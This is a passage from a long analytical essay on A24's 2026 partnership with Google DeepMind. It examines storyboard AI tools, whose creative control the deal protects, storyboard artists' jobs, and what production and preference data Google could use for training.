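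Scorsese's endorsement appears sincere, but it is also marketing by a partner of the company. He also said that "time costs money" and that the tool let him move faster without losing quality, which is close to the sales pitch Belsky criticized later that month.

### Belsky's contrast with prompted generation

*Google forms research partnership with A24 Films* (Wheatley, 2026) likened A24's plans to Scorsese's storyboards. If the comparison is right, it is hard to reconcile with Belsky's remark that the new tools won't resemble prompted generation, because FLUX.2 is a general-purpose image generator. TechRepublic contrasted A24's storyboard application with generating full video from text prompts. The outputs differ, but a tool that turns text into still images is also doing prompted generation. The resemblance is even closer if a language model writes the shot list, because the whole screenplay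 then becomes the prompt.

Belsky's contrast could still hold if the tool offers finer inputs. Wei and colleagues tested their menus with 24 people, six of them with more than a year in the film industry and the rest amateurs. They worked in pairs, a director and a cinematographer, and had 50 minutes to storyboard six lines of dialogue. Four pairs used the menus, four used the image generator DALL·E 3, and four drew by hand. The participants rated how well their partners understood their intentions on a seven-point scale:

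| Method | Felt understood by partner (7 is best) | Time pressure (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| CineVision's menus | 6.50 | 1.75 |
| DALL·E 3 | 5.12 | 4.25 |
| Drawing by hand | 4.13 | 4.75 |

The DALL·E 3 pairs spent much of their time rewording prompts and regenerating images because they could not control the results. This is some evidence that finer inputs make a tool feel different to use, even when an image generator does the drawing in both cases. The evidence is limited because each group had only eight people, DALL·E 3 dates from 2023, and the ratings measure how the work felt rather than the quality of the storyboards. The groups' ratings of their own performance also did not differ significantly.

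Once A24 releases its application, anyone with access could test Belsky's contrast by giving it only a script. If it produces a complete storyboard, it can do prompted generation, whatever other controls it has. A director could still override every panel, but on a tight schedule many would probably accept the generated panels for shots they considered minor.

The other possible difference is that audiences never see a storyboard. This would answer people who object to AI images on screen, but it wouldn't keep the model's choices out of the film. If the crew shoots Tom by the door because the panel showed him there, the audience sees a real actor performing the model's staging.

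A storyboard panel can also become footage. Arrow's studio uses AI-generated storyboard images as the first frames of video clips, and the short-drama systems that Shi and colleagues studied similarly turn still images into finished episodes. When Shi and colleagues weakened one of the earlier stages, the finished drama's automated score fell by 0.25 to 0.83 points, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 for a single clip. A human crew can correct a bad storyboard on set, but an automated pipeline may carry its faults through to the end. A24 has not announced plans to animate its panels, though current technology could do it in one more step. Shin left open whether the studio would eventually make tools for images on screen.

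## Whose creative control does the promise protect?

If the unnamed source who spoke to Reuters was right, directors who work with A24 will keep whatever control their contracts already give them. Nobody has promised anything similar to storyboard artists, designers or other crew members, who probably have more to lose from an AI storyboard tool.

"Creative control" can refer to at least four powers, which usually belong to different people.

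| Power | Who usually holds it | Closest assurance | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the finished film (final cut) | The studio, or a director who has negotiated for it | Filmmakers "retain full creative control" | Unnamed source, via Reuters |
| Deciding whether a film uses AI | The director and producers, within the studio's budget | "No directive" to use the tools | Nobody; mxdwn Movies gave no source |
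| Shaping what the tools do | The company that builds them | Filmmakers "can help shape" the technology | Eli Collins, Google DeepMind |
| Making decisions within one's own craft | Each crew member, subject to the director | None | Nobody |

In the version Kay reported, A24 keeps creative control "of its own growth", which fits none of these rows. A24 could have complete control of its growth and still require every director to use Google's software.

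### Final cut

Final cut is the contractual right to approve the version of a film that the studio releases. Studios normally keep this right, and only directors with enough bargaining power get it. The standard contract of the Directors Guild of America, the directors' union, gives a director time to prepare a first edit, but the studio can change that edit afterward.

The word "retain" in the Reuters version matters because it would protect final cut only for directors who already have it, so a newcomer without it wouldn't gain it. A24 has a reputation for deferring to its directors, but it doesn't publish their contracts, so outsiders can't tell how many have final cut.

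A storyboard tool hardly affects final cut, which lets directors choose among the shots that exist. By the time they choose, the crew has built the sets and staged the scenes, perhaps from panels that a model composed. So the promise could be true of final cut and make no difference to how A24 uses the tool.

### Can a director refuse the tools?

mxdwn Movies reports that filmmakers have not been directed to use the tools. No executive appears to have confirmed this, but the Wall Street Journal's story gives it some indirect support. Showbiz411's *Future Shock* (2026) quotes the Journal as writing that the partners "hope their partnership will include the studio's roster" of artists. They would have little reason to hope for this if they could require it, so taking part in the research was probably voluntary in June.

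A24 could also let directors decide whether to use a finished tool and still influence that choice through the budget. Suppose a director asks for a storyboard artist for six weeks, and the producer replies that there is no money for one because the budget was planned around the AI tool. The director can still refuse to use AI, but would then have to draw the storyboards or shoot without them. The director of a $300 million hit could probably get the artist anyway, while a first-time director might not even ask for one.

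Directors do have some protection through their union, whose 2023 agreement required employers to consult them about using generative AI for a film's creative elements. The lawyer Ivy Kagan Bierman told IndieWire, in comments reprinted by Loeb & Loeb (2023), that if companies only had to notify directors, directors would have "no involvement whatsoever" in the decision. In Bierman's view, consultation has to be meaningful and take the director's notes into account. Even then, the employer can go ahead over the director's objections. The agreement ran until the end of June 2026, so protection on later films depends on whatever replaced it.

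### A say in what gets built

Named executives have discussed this power most. In the statement Gonzalez reprinted, Shin gave the studio a bigger role than the artists, since A24 wants to "dictate" what gets built and the artists get "a voice". Kay reported that the collaboration would be "research-led and filmmaker-informed", which suggests that DeepMind's researchers will lead and the filmmakers will advise.

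Google has worked with directors in this way before. Google's *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* describes a year of inviting filmmakers to its labs to "co-create new tools", including features for Eliza McNitt's short film *Ancestra*. A director who works closely with DeepMind's researchers can therefore plausibly get them to build something useful. Belsky wrote in the post quoted by Attack of the Fanboy that there are better uses of the technology "to discover", and filmmakers who join before A24 and DeepMind have settled on a design should have more influence than those who join later.

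But few directors can take part at that stage. Most directors who eventually use the tools will get software that reflects other people's preferences, much as they do with any other product they didn't design.

### The backlash and A24's reply

Many of the critics quoted Kane Parsons, the 20-year-old director of *Backrooms*, A24's highest-grossing film. Earlier in June, Parsons had said in an interview that he would probably make generative AI "disappear forever" if he could snap his fingers and do it. Den of Geek quoted him as saying of using such tools, "It defeats the purpose entirely for me." Landymore's *A24 Fans in Meltdown After It Enters AI Partnership With Google* reports that he also called generative AI "less like innovation than a symptom of a broader cultural and economic rot". Salon shortened this to "cultural rot", although Parsons had called AI a symptom of the rot.

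Parsons made these remarks before the announcement, so he wasn't judging the deal. But they make him an obvious test of whether A24's directors can refuse AI. If he makes another A24 film without it, that will be weak evidence of a general right to refuse, because few directors have as much leverage.

The filmmaker and actress Justine Bateman criticized the deal, telling A24's directors to expect to have their films "altered against your wishes". She pointed to Google's work on the version of *The Wizard of Oz* shown at the Sphere in Las Vegas. Her warning is about final cut and what happens to a film after its release. The reported terms give Google no A24 films to alter, but A24 could already alter a film with any company's software if the director's contract allowed it. The danger is real, but it depends much more on directors' contracts than on this partnership.

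Fans mostly objected to A24 working with generative AI at all. Kotaku found several posts from people cancelling AAA24, the studio's membership scheme, though nobody has reported how many members left. One fan quoted by Den of Geek found the deal absurd because so much of the marketing for *Backrooms* had celebrated Blender, a 3D program that anyone can use. That fan was happy with computer-made images as long as a person made them. The fans behind a petition, *End A24's partnership with Google to Develop AI tools*, argued that AI would harm the employment of human artists "even when used for things like storyboarding", and objected to the growth of data centers.

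A24 had used AI before. Kotaku recalled the AI-generated posters for *Civil War* in 2024, and The A.V. Club mentioned *The Brutalist*, whose makers used AI to refine the actors' Hungarian pronunciation. Those filmmakers chose the tool for their own film, but marketing departments usually handle posters, so a director with final cut can still find AI images advertising the film.

Shin replied that A24 would rather have a seat at the table than be on the sidelines. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks AI tools are coming anyway and wants artists to influence them, but it doesn't answer the fans who want A24 to refuse generative AI or those who asked what would happen to storyboard artists. Boardroom's *A24 Built Its Brand on Artists; Now It’s Betting on AI* (2026) disputed the sidelines metaphor, arguing that a studio that publicly rejected AI would be "on the field, defending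 cinema and filmmakers".

The deal's defenders have mostly been journalists. Boardroom quotes Brian Welk of IndieWire, who wrote that if A24 can shape the tools and get them early for the people it works with, "all the better for it". Dotan (2026), in *Hollywood's AI Anxiety on Full Display as Google's A24 Investment Draws Fire*, called the announcement "fairly innocuous" and the pushback "understandable but misplaced". In No Film School's *What You Need to Know About A24's Partnership with Google DeepMind*, the writer wanted filmmakers involved in new technology but didn't want anyone to lose a job. Scorsese endorsed another company's product before this deal, but no prominent director appears to have publicly endorsed the partnership itself.

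Opposition inside the industry is also hard to measure. Barmack's *A24, Google DeepMind and the Dangerous Business of Selling Cool* says that "a big slice of Hollywood" wants the deal to collapse, for reasons unrelated to jobs. Barmack thinks Google is using A24's credibility to make its AI plans look cooler and safer. If so, A24's directors have another reason for concern, which none of the four powers covers. They helped build that reputation and had no announced say in letting Google use it.

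The only public response from an A24 director since June seems to be Adam Wingard's refusal to discuss AI storyboards at Comic-Con, where he said only "next question". mxdwn Movies took this as support for human art, partly because Wingard also talked about basing *Onslaught* on his experience as the parent of a three-year-old. His refusal is weak evidence of his views, because a director promoting an A24 film has good reasons to avoid the subject whatever his opinion or experience of the tools.

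### Why a director can gain control while a storyboard artist loses it

In the invented kitchen scene, Tom tells Mara that he has sold their late mother's house. The director describes the scene to a storyboard artist, who comes back with sketches. One shows Tom through the window, standing outside with the keys in his hand, so the audience sees him hesitate before Mara knows he is there. The director hadn't asked for this but likes it, and it ends up in the film. The director could have rejected the sketch, so the artist never had the final say, but the artist still got to interpret the scene and propose something.

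With an AI tool, the director can type a description and get four storyboard frames in a few minutes, without waiting for an artist, explaining the idea to one, or arguing over details. In that sense, the director has more control over the storyboard. The storyboard artist has no control if the production no longer hires one, and very little if the job is now to correct hands and match costumes in generated panels.

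Some of the artist's decisions pass to the model, so the director doesn't gain all the control the artist loses. A critic quoted by Domus (2026) made a similar point in calling AI "an outsourced service" and not a tool. The director now works with a program that usually picks something conventional, instead of a collaborator who could explain a choice.

Visual-effects professionals cited in the same article say instead that AI lets artists work faster and with more creative possibilities. They point out that machine learning has for years automated technical jobs such as rotoscoping (tracing a moving figure frame by frame to separate it from its background). Their view fits rotoscoping, because the effects artist normally runs the software and judges the result. A storyboard generator could work the same way if A24 gave it to storyboard artists. The effect on the crew therefore depends heavily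 on who operates the tool, and neither company has said who that will be. ScreenHub also wrote that the fate of existing storyboard artists "goes unsaid".

Even if Belsky is sincere about wanting better films and not cheaper or faster ones, a tool built for better storyboards can still reduce the time for which a production needs an artist. No Film School offered a more hopeful possibility, that AI could lead to more films and so to more opportunities. Simple arithmetic shows what this would take. If $N$ is the number of films that hire storyboard artists and $d$ is the average number of days of work on each, the total work is

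$$W = N \times d.$$

If the tool cut the artist's time on a film from, say, 40 days to 10 (made-up figures), the number of such films would have to quadruple to keep the total amount of work the same. Growth on that scale seems unlikely. Low-budget films that could never afford a storyboard artist would benefit without taking work from anyone, but they wouldn't create storyboard work either.

Scorsese's endorsement doesn't help much in determining whose creative control the promise protects. He has always drawn his own storyboards, so when he tries an AI tool, he is mostly replacing his own labor.

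### Storyboard artists' jobs and the unions

Bonk (2026) wrote in *A24 Takes On Google Money Build AI Tools* that "at least 2,000 working storyboard artists in the Hollywood system" are at risk. The origin of this figure is unclear. It probably didn't come from a government count, because official US employment statistics have no separate category for storyboard artists. It may also include artists who work on animated films and series, where storyboarding is a much larger part of production than in the live-action films that A24 mostly makes.

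Only a small share of these artists can work for A24 at any time. Even if the studio made 20 films a year and hired two storyboard artists for each, it would hire 40 people, or 2% of 2,000. Nobody has reported that A24 has replaced an artist. The Blaze inferred from the existence of the storyboard application that such artists will "likely be on the chopping block". Jobs would be at greater risk if Google sold a successful tool to every other studio.

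Showbiz411 predicted on the day of the announcement that the actors' union and the other guilds would be furious. The main reports of the backlash instead quoted fans and individual filmmakers. The unions with the most direct interest in storyboards are the Art Directors Guild, which represents storyboard artists on live-action films, and the Animation Guild, which represents those in animation. Neither seems to have made a prominent statement about A24's tool.

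The Animation Guild had already raised the wider issue when it and several other artists' organizations commissioned a survey of 300 people in the entertainment industry, published in early 2024. According to Boardroom's summary, three quarters of respondents said AI had supported cutting, reducing or consolidating jobs at their companies. The study estimated that AI would adversely affect nearly 204,000 positions within three years, with concept artists among the most exposed. "Adversely affect" is broader than "eliminate", and the groups that commissioned the survey had an interest in its findings. The estimate is a forecast based on respondents' expectations, so it doesn't measure how many jobs AI has displaced.

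Parts of the industry have since tried to agree on principles. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, describes private talks that the producer Kathleen Kennedy convened among Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and technology companies. In August 2026 the group published a framework in favor of "human-controlled AI". Like A24's "creative control", the phrase doesn't specify whose control it means, so it also covers a producer who replaces a storyboard artist with a program.

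Film crews already have a narrower protection in the main 2024 contract between the studios and IATSE, the union that includes the Art Directors Guild and the Animation Guild. Under that contract, an employer can't require crew members to write AI prompts in a way that displaces another employee the contract covers. A storyboard artist could therefore object if a producer made an art department assistant generate the panels instead. The clause would help the artist much less if the director chose to write the prompts.

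## What does "no access to the films" keep out of Google's training data?

If the press reports are right, the deal gives Google neither copies of A24's finished films nor permission to train on them. But filmmakers who test a storyboard tool produce scripts, rejected frames, complaints and other material that could improve Google's models, and the reported restriction may leave most of it available to Google.

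### What a film library would give Google

A studio has better copies of its films than anyone else. Uncompressed 4K film takes up about 800 megabytes per second, compared with about 2 for a 4K stream. Compression removes detail that viewers rarely notice, but a model trained on compressed video can learn the smears and blocks that compression leaves. Studios also keep versions without titles or subtitles, and separate soundtracks for dialogue, music and effects. Developers often shrink video before training on it, so they wouldn't need all the extra detail, but clean pictures without text would still be useful.

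Studios also have unusually good descriptions to pair with those pictures. Distributors commonly ask for a document that lists every shot and line of dialogue with its exact timing, for use in subtitling and dubbing. A developer who had this document, the script and the camera crew's lens records could train a model on what the director intended as well as what is visible. Without them, developers often have another AI model write the captions, which might record that a man is standing by a door but not that he is supposed to look ready to leave.

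A license from A24 would also remove the risk of the studio suing Google for training on the licensed films. But A24 could only license rights it held, and it has distributed many films that other companies produced.

Under the reported terms, the partnership gives Google none of this. The restriction matters mainly for fine-tuning, because a model trained on films paired with good descriptions could learn to light and frame scenes the way A24's directors do.

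### Access and use

Google can have access to a film without having permission to train on it. For example, a studio can store a rough cut on Google's computers under a contract that forbids training.

A24 could even train a Google model on its own films. Suppose A24 Labs uploads 20 films to a private account on Google's cloud and fine-tunes an image model there for its own directors. The films would change that model's parameters, although nobody at DeepMind had watched them or could use the fine-tuned model. Google's standard business terms allow this. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the company won't train on a customer's data without "prior permission or instruction", and a customer who orders fine-tuning has given that instruction.

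A24 could fairly say that arrangement gives DeepMind no access to its library. Fans who had heard that the films were off-limits might still be surprised that a Google model had been trained on them. Nobody has reported that A24 has made such an arrangement or plans to.

### Library and production material

The reports that Google gets no access to the "library" seem to refer to finished films. TheWrap listed *Backrooms*, *The Drama* and *Marty Supreme* as part of the library, and all three had already come out. Other outlets said the restriction also covers "data", but left unclear whose data they meant. Salon (2026) wrote that Google gets no access to "A24's data or content library". In that wording, the data clearly belongs to the studio and could include production material. But Salon was summarizing the Wall Street Journal's story, so its wording is weak evidence of what the contract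 says.

Footage uploaded during production can later become part of A24's library. Suppose a director uploads a rough cut in March to plan extra shots, and A24 finishes the film in December. Many of the shots in the March file are now in the finished film. A ban on library access would cover the finished film, but it might not cover the March file unless the contract dealt with films still in production.

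The amount of production material can also be much larger than the library. If a crew shoots 20 hours of footage for every hour that ends up on screen (an invented but plausible ratio), a two-hour film produces 40 hours. Eight such films would produce

$$8 \times 40 = 320\ \text{hours},$$

which is more than the 300 or so hours in A24's whole library. A storyboard tool needs none of this footage, because people use it before the shoot. An editing tool would need a lot of it. Neither company has announced an editing tool, but Shin's "workflows behind the scenes" could easily include editing.

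### What a storyboard tool would collect

Storyboarding the invented kitchen scene, with 30 shots and four candidate frames for each, would produce at least six kinds of data that could help a developer. The table shows which kinds Google would not get under each reported wording.

The last column uses the most generous interpretation of "not a data-training deal", the phrase Rooprai and Chmielewski reported, which is that Google may not train on anything it receives through the partnership.

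| Data | Example from the kitchen scene | "No library access" | "No library or data" | "Not a data-training deal", read as a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts and reference art | The screenplay and photographs of Mara's apron | Not excluded | Excluded, if "data" means all of A24's data | Google could hold it but not train on it |
| Generated frames | All 120 candidates | Not excluded | Unclear, because a model made them | Google could hold them but not train on them |
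| Choices and corrections | The director keeps frame 3 and moves Tom to the window | Not excluded | Unclear, because a director made the choice but the software recorded it | Google could hold them but not train on them |
| Written feedback | "Tom is always by the door" | Not excluded | Probably not excluded, because Google expects feedback | Google could read it but not train on it |
| Usage logs | The director regenerated shot 12 nine times | Not excluded | Probably not excluded, if the company running the tool keeps them | Google could study them but not train on them |
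| Test sets | Difficult scenes for comparing versions of the tool | Not excluded, unless they contain finished films | Excluded, if they contain A24's data | Not excluded, because testing isn't training |

The restriction on library access would therefore exclude almost none of the material a storyboard tool handles. A24 may still have had good reasons to negotiate it, since it protects the studio's most valuable property. But it mainly guards against a different kind of deal, in which a studio hands over its back catalogue.

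The wording that adds "data" could exclude much more, but its broadest reading is hard to square with how the tool would have to work. A tool can't storyboard a scene without some description of it, and usually the description is the script. If the model runs on Google's computers, the script has to pass through them. A24 reportedly gets the use of DeepMind's infrastructure, so a contract that kept every piece of A24's data off Google's computers would defeat one purpose of the deal. It is more likely that the contract allows Google to process some material for limited purposes. (A24 could also avoid the problem by running a model on its own computers, but nobody has reported where its storyboard tool runs.)

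Gonzalez reports Shin as saying that A24 is working "side-by-side with DeepMind's researchers," which raises a similar difficulty. A researcher who sits next to a director testing a tool will see parts of an unfinished film, even if nobody sends Google a file. Film companies usually handle this with confidentiality agreements, which restrict what people can repeat but don't stop them from learning from what they see.

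Google says on its help page for Flow, an AI filmmaking tool, that it "won't claim ownership" of the content people generate, but a user can own a frame and still have agreed to let Google train on it. Training a model on generated frames alone improves it little, because it could already make them. The frames become much more useful with a record of which ones an experienced director kept.

Directors' tastes can influence a product even under a complete ban on training, because developers also use test sets, which are fixed collections of tasks for comparing versions of a model. For example, A24's filmmakers could write 200 scenes that are difficult to storyboard and rate the panels that each version produces. The model would never be trained on these scenes, but the ratings would help Google decide which version to release.

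### How a director's choices can train a model

When a director picks one frame from four, the choice shows that the director preferred that frame to each of the other three. Developers often use such preference data to train a second model that scores pictures. The scoring model looks at a frame and its description and gives it a number, $s$. A standard formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s and call the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two frames, $A$ and $B$, into the probability that a person prefers $A$:

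$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 73% if $A$ scores one point higher, and 88% if $A$ scores two points higher.

Suppose the scoring model gave 0.2 to a frame of Tom outside the window and 0.9 to a frame of Tom by the door, but the director chooses the window frame. The window frame's score minus the door frame's is −0.7, so the formula gave the director's choice a probability of only 33%. The training program adjusts the scoring model's settings to make that choice more probable, which raises the window frame's score relative to the door frame's. It repeats this many times across all the comparisons, and the scoring model gradually comes to give higher scores to the sort of frame this director keeps.

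The developer can then use the scores to decide which candidates a filmmaker sees first, or to fine-tune the image model so it produces higher-scoring frames. Some methods adjust the image model directly from the comparisons, without a scoring model.

The kitchen scene gives

$$30 \times (4 - 1) = 90$$

comparisons. If the director storyboards a whole film of 1,200 shots in the same way, the total is

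$$1{,}200 \times 3 = 3{,}600.$$

The three comparisons from each shot overlap because they all involve the same chosen frame. They also don't show how the director would rank the rejected frames. If the tool required directors to rank all four frames, each shot would give six comparisons instead of three, and the film would give 7,200. Few directors would tolerate that while making a film, but they might in a research session.

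Many of the comparisons would have little to do with taste. In the earlier illustration, only about 33% of frames were free of mistakes. If the director always keeps a correct frame when there is one, only about 0.5 comparisons per shot, on average, would be between two correct frames. That is about 15 of the 90 comparisons in the scene and 620 of the 3,600 in the film. The rest would mostly teach a model to avoid obvious mistakes, which is useful to Google but isn't specific to A24's directors. As the image model gets more reliable, a larger share of the choices will reflect taste.

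One film's 3,600 comparisons would have little effect on a general-purpose image model, since public collections of image preferences can contain hundreds of thousands. They could be enough to fine-tune a scoring model for a narrow job such as choosing storyboard panels. They would also be unusually good, because the person choosing would know the story, the previous shot and what the crew could film. Most people who rate images for AI companies see a picture and a short description.

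Corrections can teach a model more than choices can. If the director drags Tom from the door to the window, the tool can record the original frame as rejected and the new one as preferred. The two frames are otherwise nearly identical, so comparing them isolates the change the director wanted. A developer with thousands of such corrections could train a model to suggest less conventional staging, or to keep a character's position consistent with the plot. With enough data from one director, the model might learn that person's habits.

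No Film School raised this worry soon after the announcement, asking what happens when a tool has "learned some workflow" from filmmakers without paying them. The article also imagined a studio using ten years of such learning to replace a director, though predicting which of four panels a director will keep is much simpler than directing a film. The worry about pay is reasonable, because nobody has said whether A24's filmmakers would get anything for data that improved a Google product.

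Preference data would be hard to separate from production material. A record that the director chose "frame 3" is useless for training without the four frames and the description of the shot. Anyone who holds the usable record for the kitchen scene therefore holds 120 pictures of it and a written outline of all 30 shots. A contract that let Google keep filmmakers' choices but not their production material would need terms explaining how that could work.

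Nobody has reported that Google is collecting preference data from A24's filmmakers. It is also unknown whether A24's storyboard tool saves rejected frames. The calculation shows what data ordinary use of such a tool could produce. A contract that mentioned only the library wouldn't prevent Google from collecting that data.

### Improving a tool without training

Feedback can improve a product without changing a model's settings. Suppose the director complains that the tool keeps putting Tom by the door. A DeepMind engineer reads the complaint, talks to two other directors with the same problem, and adds a floor plan on which filmmakers can place their characters. The image model is the same as before, and no one has trained it on the kitchen scene.

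Google announced that the two teams would test tools together, and The Next Web wrote that DeepMind gets "real-time feedback from working directors". Google could therefore learn a great deal from A24 even if the claim that this isn't a data-training deal is completely true.

According to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, trained teams review feedback on at least one Google product, the research assistant Gemini Notebook, to find and fix problems. Google also uses this feedback to develop "machine-learning technologies".

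Contracts often give a company more freedom to use a customer's feedback than the customer's files. In its terms for US government customers, Google Cloud (2019) left customers the rights to their own data but reserved the right to use their suggestions about its services "without restriction and without obligation". Those terms are old and were for a very different kind of customer, so they aren't evidence of what A24 signed. But clauses like this are common in software contracts, because a company that had to get permission to use every suggestion would struggle to improve its products.

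Such a clause would matter more in a research partnership than in ordinary customer feedback, where a report of a broken button reveals very little. A director who spends an hour explaining how to build tension in a kitchen scene may be revealing a working method, and under a clause like the one from 2019, Google could build that method into a tool for everyone.

### Google's terms for businesses and for consumers

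Google's published rules on user data differ between products, so a filmmaker could upload the same sketch to two Google services and let Google train on it through one but not the other. The table compares Google's cloud platform for businesses with Flow, its filmmaking tool for subscribers, as of November 2026. Google (2026) set out the rules for Flow in a privacy notice that took effect on 19 May, about a month before the A24 deal.

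| | Google Cloud's AI platform | Google Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' material | Only with the customer's permission or instruction | Google uses it by default to develop "machine learning technologies" |
| Material covered | The customer's data | Uploads, generated images and video, usage information and feedback |
| How to change the default | The customer can give permission | The user can switch off "Help improve Flow" |
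| Monitoring and review | Google may log prompts to detect abuse | Human reviewers read and annotate a sample |
| Storage | Depends on the feature; temporary caches last up to 24 hours | Projects last until the user deletes them; reviewed conversations last up to 18 months |

The business terms are much stricter. The ban on training without permission also covers models that Google hasn't fully released, which matters because the partnership will probably test unfinished models. But one of the platform's interfaces stores prompts, responses and the state of a conversation unless the customer turns storage off. In the language of the A24 reports, a business customer by default gives Google some access but no right to train.

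In the notice for Flow, Google asks users not to submit confidential information or anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. An unreleased screenplay is that kind of material. Users can prevent this use of their data by switching off "Help improve Flow", but that doesn't delete conversations reviewers have already read, which Google keeps separately from the user's account.

Google Workspace, the company's paid package of email, documents and other office software, is a less clear case. On its privacy page for AI in Workspace, Google says it doesn't use customers' content to train generative models outside their organization without permission. Users on many Workspace plans can also open Flow. In an earlier *Privacy Notice* for its experimental creative tools, Google promised not to train its generative models on the data of signed-in Workspace users. The May 2026 notice for Flow doesn't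 include that promise. Google may have moved it elsewhere, since Workspace has its own terms, but a film company relying on it would want to ask Google whether it still applies.

Google's Workspace rules also protect content while letting the company learn from people's choices. *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* says Google may use anonymized or combined records of people "accepting or rejecting spelling suggestions" to improve features such as spell check. These records are a simple kind of preference data. Spelling choices reveal much less than a director's choice of shots, and Google limits this use to Workspace features. Still, the A24 contract could contain a similar distinction between content and choices.

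### Which terms apply to A24?

Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of these published terms govern A24's work with DeepMind. Companies that do research together normally negotiate their own contract, which would usually take priority over the standard terms.

Google's standard rules for unfinished AI products also seem a poor fit for a film studio. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use such products only for testing and forbid them to show the output to third parties, unless Google permits more in writing. A production designer from an outside company might count as a third party, so a director could need written permission to show that designer a storyboard made with the tool. Google exempts several models, including the video model Veo 3.1 Lite, when customers use them through its cloud platform, but an experimental tool from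 DeepMind wouldn't automatically be exempt. A24 therefore probably negotiated more suitable terms.

The standard terms can also change. Google Cloud's change log shows that the company added the training restriction to its service terms in August 2023 and revised those terms 11 times between January and July 2026. Most of these revisions were minor, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the training restriction. But if A24 does rely on the standard terms, the version that applied at the start of a multi-year partnership could be replaced before the partnership ends.

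A24's contract is probably closer to the business terms than to the rules for Flow, because A24 has unreleased films to protect, lawyers to negotiate for it, and directors who would be furious if their scripts ended up in a training set. But the business terms allow training with permission, and a research contract is an obvious place for A24 to give that permission for some kinds of data. One sentence allowing Google to use "feedback and interaction data" to improve its models would cover all 3,600 comparisons from the invented film without giving Google access to the library.

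A24's contract may not cover everyone who works on its films, either. Many crew members are freelancers who use their own computers and software. If a costume designer uploads sketches for an A24 film to a personal Flow account and leaves "Help improve Flow" on, Google can use those sketches under Flow's rules. The designer might be breaking a confidentiality agreement with the studio, but Google would still have received production material from the film outside the partnership.

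## Could Google's models already have learned from A24's films?

Google's models have probably learned something from A24's trailers, clips and stills, because Google trains on YouTube videos and public web pages, where such material is easy to find. Nobody has published evidence that Google trained on any particular A24 film. The reported assurance about the library concerns only what A24 supplies under the 2026 deal, so it could be true whether or not Google had already trained on A24's films.

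### What Google has disclosed

Google usually publishes a model card with each model it releases, a short document about how it built and tested the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), the company trained its Veo 3 video generator on video, audio and images, and used several Gemini models to caption the clips. It filtered the videos for safety, quality and "compliance", which it didn't define, and removed duplicates and "conceptually similar videos". It didn't say where any of the videos came from. For Veo 3.1 Lite, Google DeepMind (2026) referred readers to the Veo 3 card.

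Google has since introduced a newer family of video models called Omni, which can edit existing footage as well as generate clips. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), published at the launch in May, adds text to the list of data types and again names no source. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, told The Verge (2026) that Omni Flash has "a lot" more world knowledge than Veo because of Gemini's training data. So what Google used to train Gemini matters for video too. The newest version on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page is Omni 1.2 Flash, which came out on 5 November 2026 and makes clips of up to 15 seconds (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026).

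Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which European Union law requires, describes Gemini's data in slightly more detail. It covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes image models that could draw storyboard panels, but it does not cover Veo or Omni. Google lists crawled web pages, data from users of its products, and datasets it "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". The video data includes "performances, video clips, and video effects", but "performances" is a broad term that could mean feature films, school plays or many other things.

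The summary doesn't name YouTube, although YouTube videos could fall under either user data or business operations. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, written by researchers who track these summaries, criticizes Google for providing only one for a whole family of models, even when the models differ significantly.

In the summary, Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro, meaning that the original training data stops there. *Marty Supreme*, *The Drama* and *Backrooms*, the three films TheWrap cited as examples of the library, all came out later, so the finished films can't have been in that data. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) and *Civil War* (2024) could have been. Google adds that it may update the models after the cut-off, and its newer models presumably have later cut-offs.

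### Training on YouTube

Google was more open about YouTube when reporters asked. At a press briefing on 24 September 2024, YouTube's chief product officer, Johanna Voolich, said that the company's AI models had learned from public internet data "as well as some YouTube content", according to Telecom Live's *Did Google use YouTube videos to train its new AI video model*.

CNBC's *Creators say they didn't know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025) brought the practice wider attention the following June. An unnamed source told CNBC that Google was using YouTube's catalog of 20 billion videos to train Gemini and Veo 3. Google confirmed that it trains on YouTube videos, but said it uses only a subset and honors specific agreements with creators and media companies. A YouTube spokesperson, quoted by Net Influencer, said, "We've always used YouTube content to make our products better". The spokesperson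 also pointed to protections for creators' image and likeness, but these wouldn't protect a studio's cinematography.

People who upload videos can't opt out of Google's own training, as TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* reported. YouTube has a setting that controls whether it may share videos with other companies for training. But YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* describes those companies as separate from Google, so a studio that leaves the setting off doesn't prevent DeepMind from using its trailers.

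Google's legal basis for training on YouTube videos is the license that every uploader grants. Mahavadi, in *Is Google Using YouTube's Video Library for AI Training?*, describes this license as royalty-free and sublicensable, so YouTube pays nothing for it and can pass the rights on. But uploaders can only license what they own. Google can argue that A24 agreed to the use of a trailer it uploaded itself, but a fan who uploads ten minutes of *Civil War* has no rights to give, so Google would need another justification for training on that clip.

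A24 could also be one of the media companies with a specific agreement. Nobody has reported that it is, or what terms on training such agreements usually include.

### How A24's films could have ended up in the data

The table lists the likeliest routes. Each is a possibility, and there is no published evidence that Google used any particular item.

| Material | What a model could learn from it | What might have kept it out |
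|---|---|---|
| Trailers and clips on A24's own YouTube channel | The look of a film's most striking shots | An agreement between A24 and YouTube |
| Scenes that fans upload | Longer stretches of a film, often cropped or blurry | YouTube's copyright matching, or Google's quality filter |
| Reviews and video essays | Short excerpts, with someone explaining why they work | Google's quality filter |
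| Stills, posters and screenplays on websites | Faces, costumes, composition and dialogue | The website's own settings |

A24's trailers are the most obvious source, but they contain little of each film. If each of the 150 films in the library had a trailer of two and a half minutes, the trailers would run for

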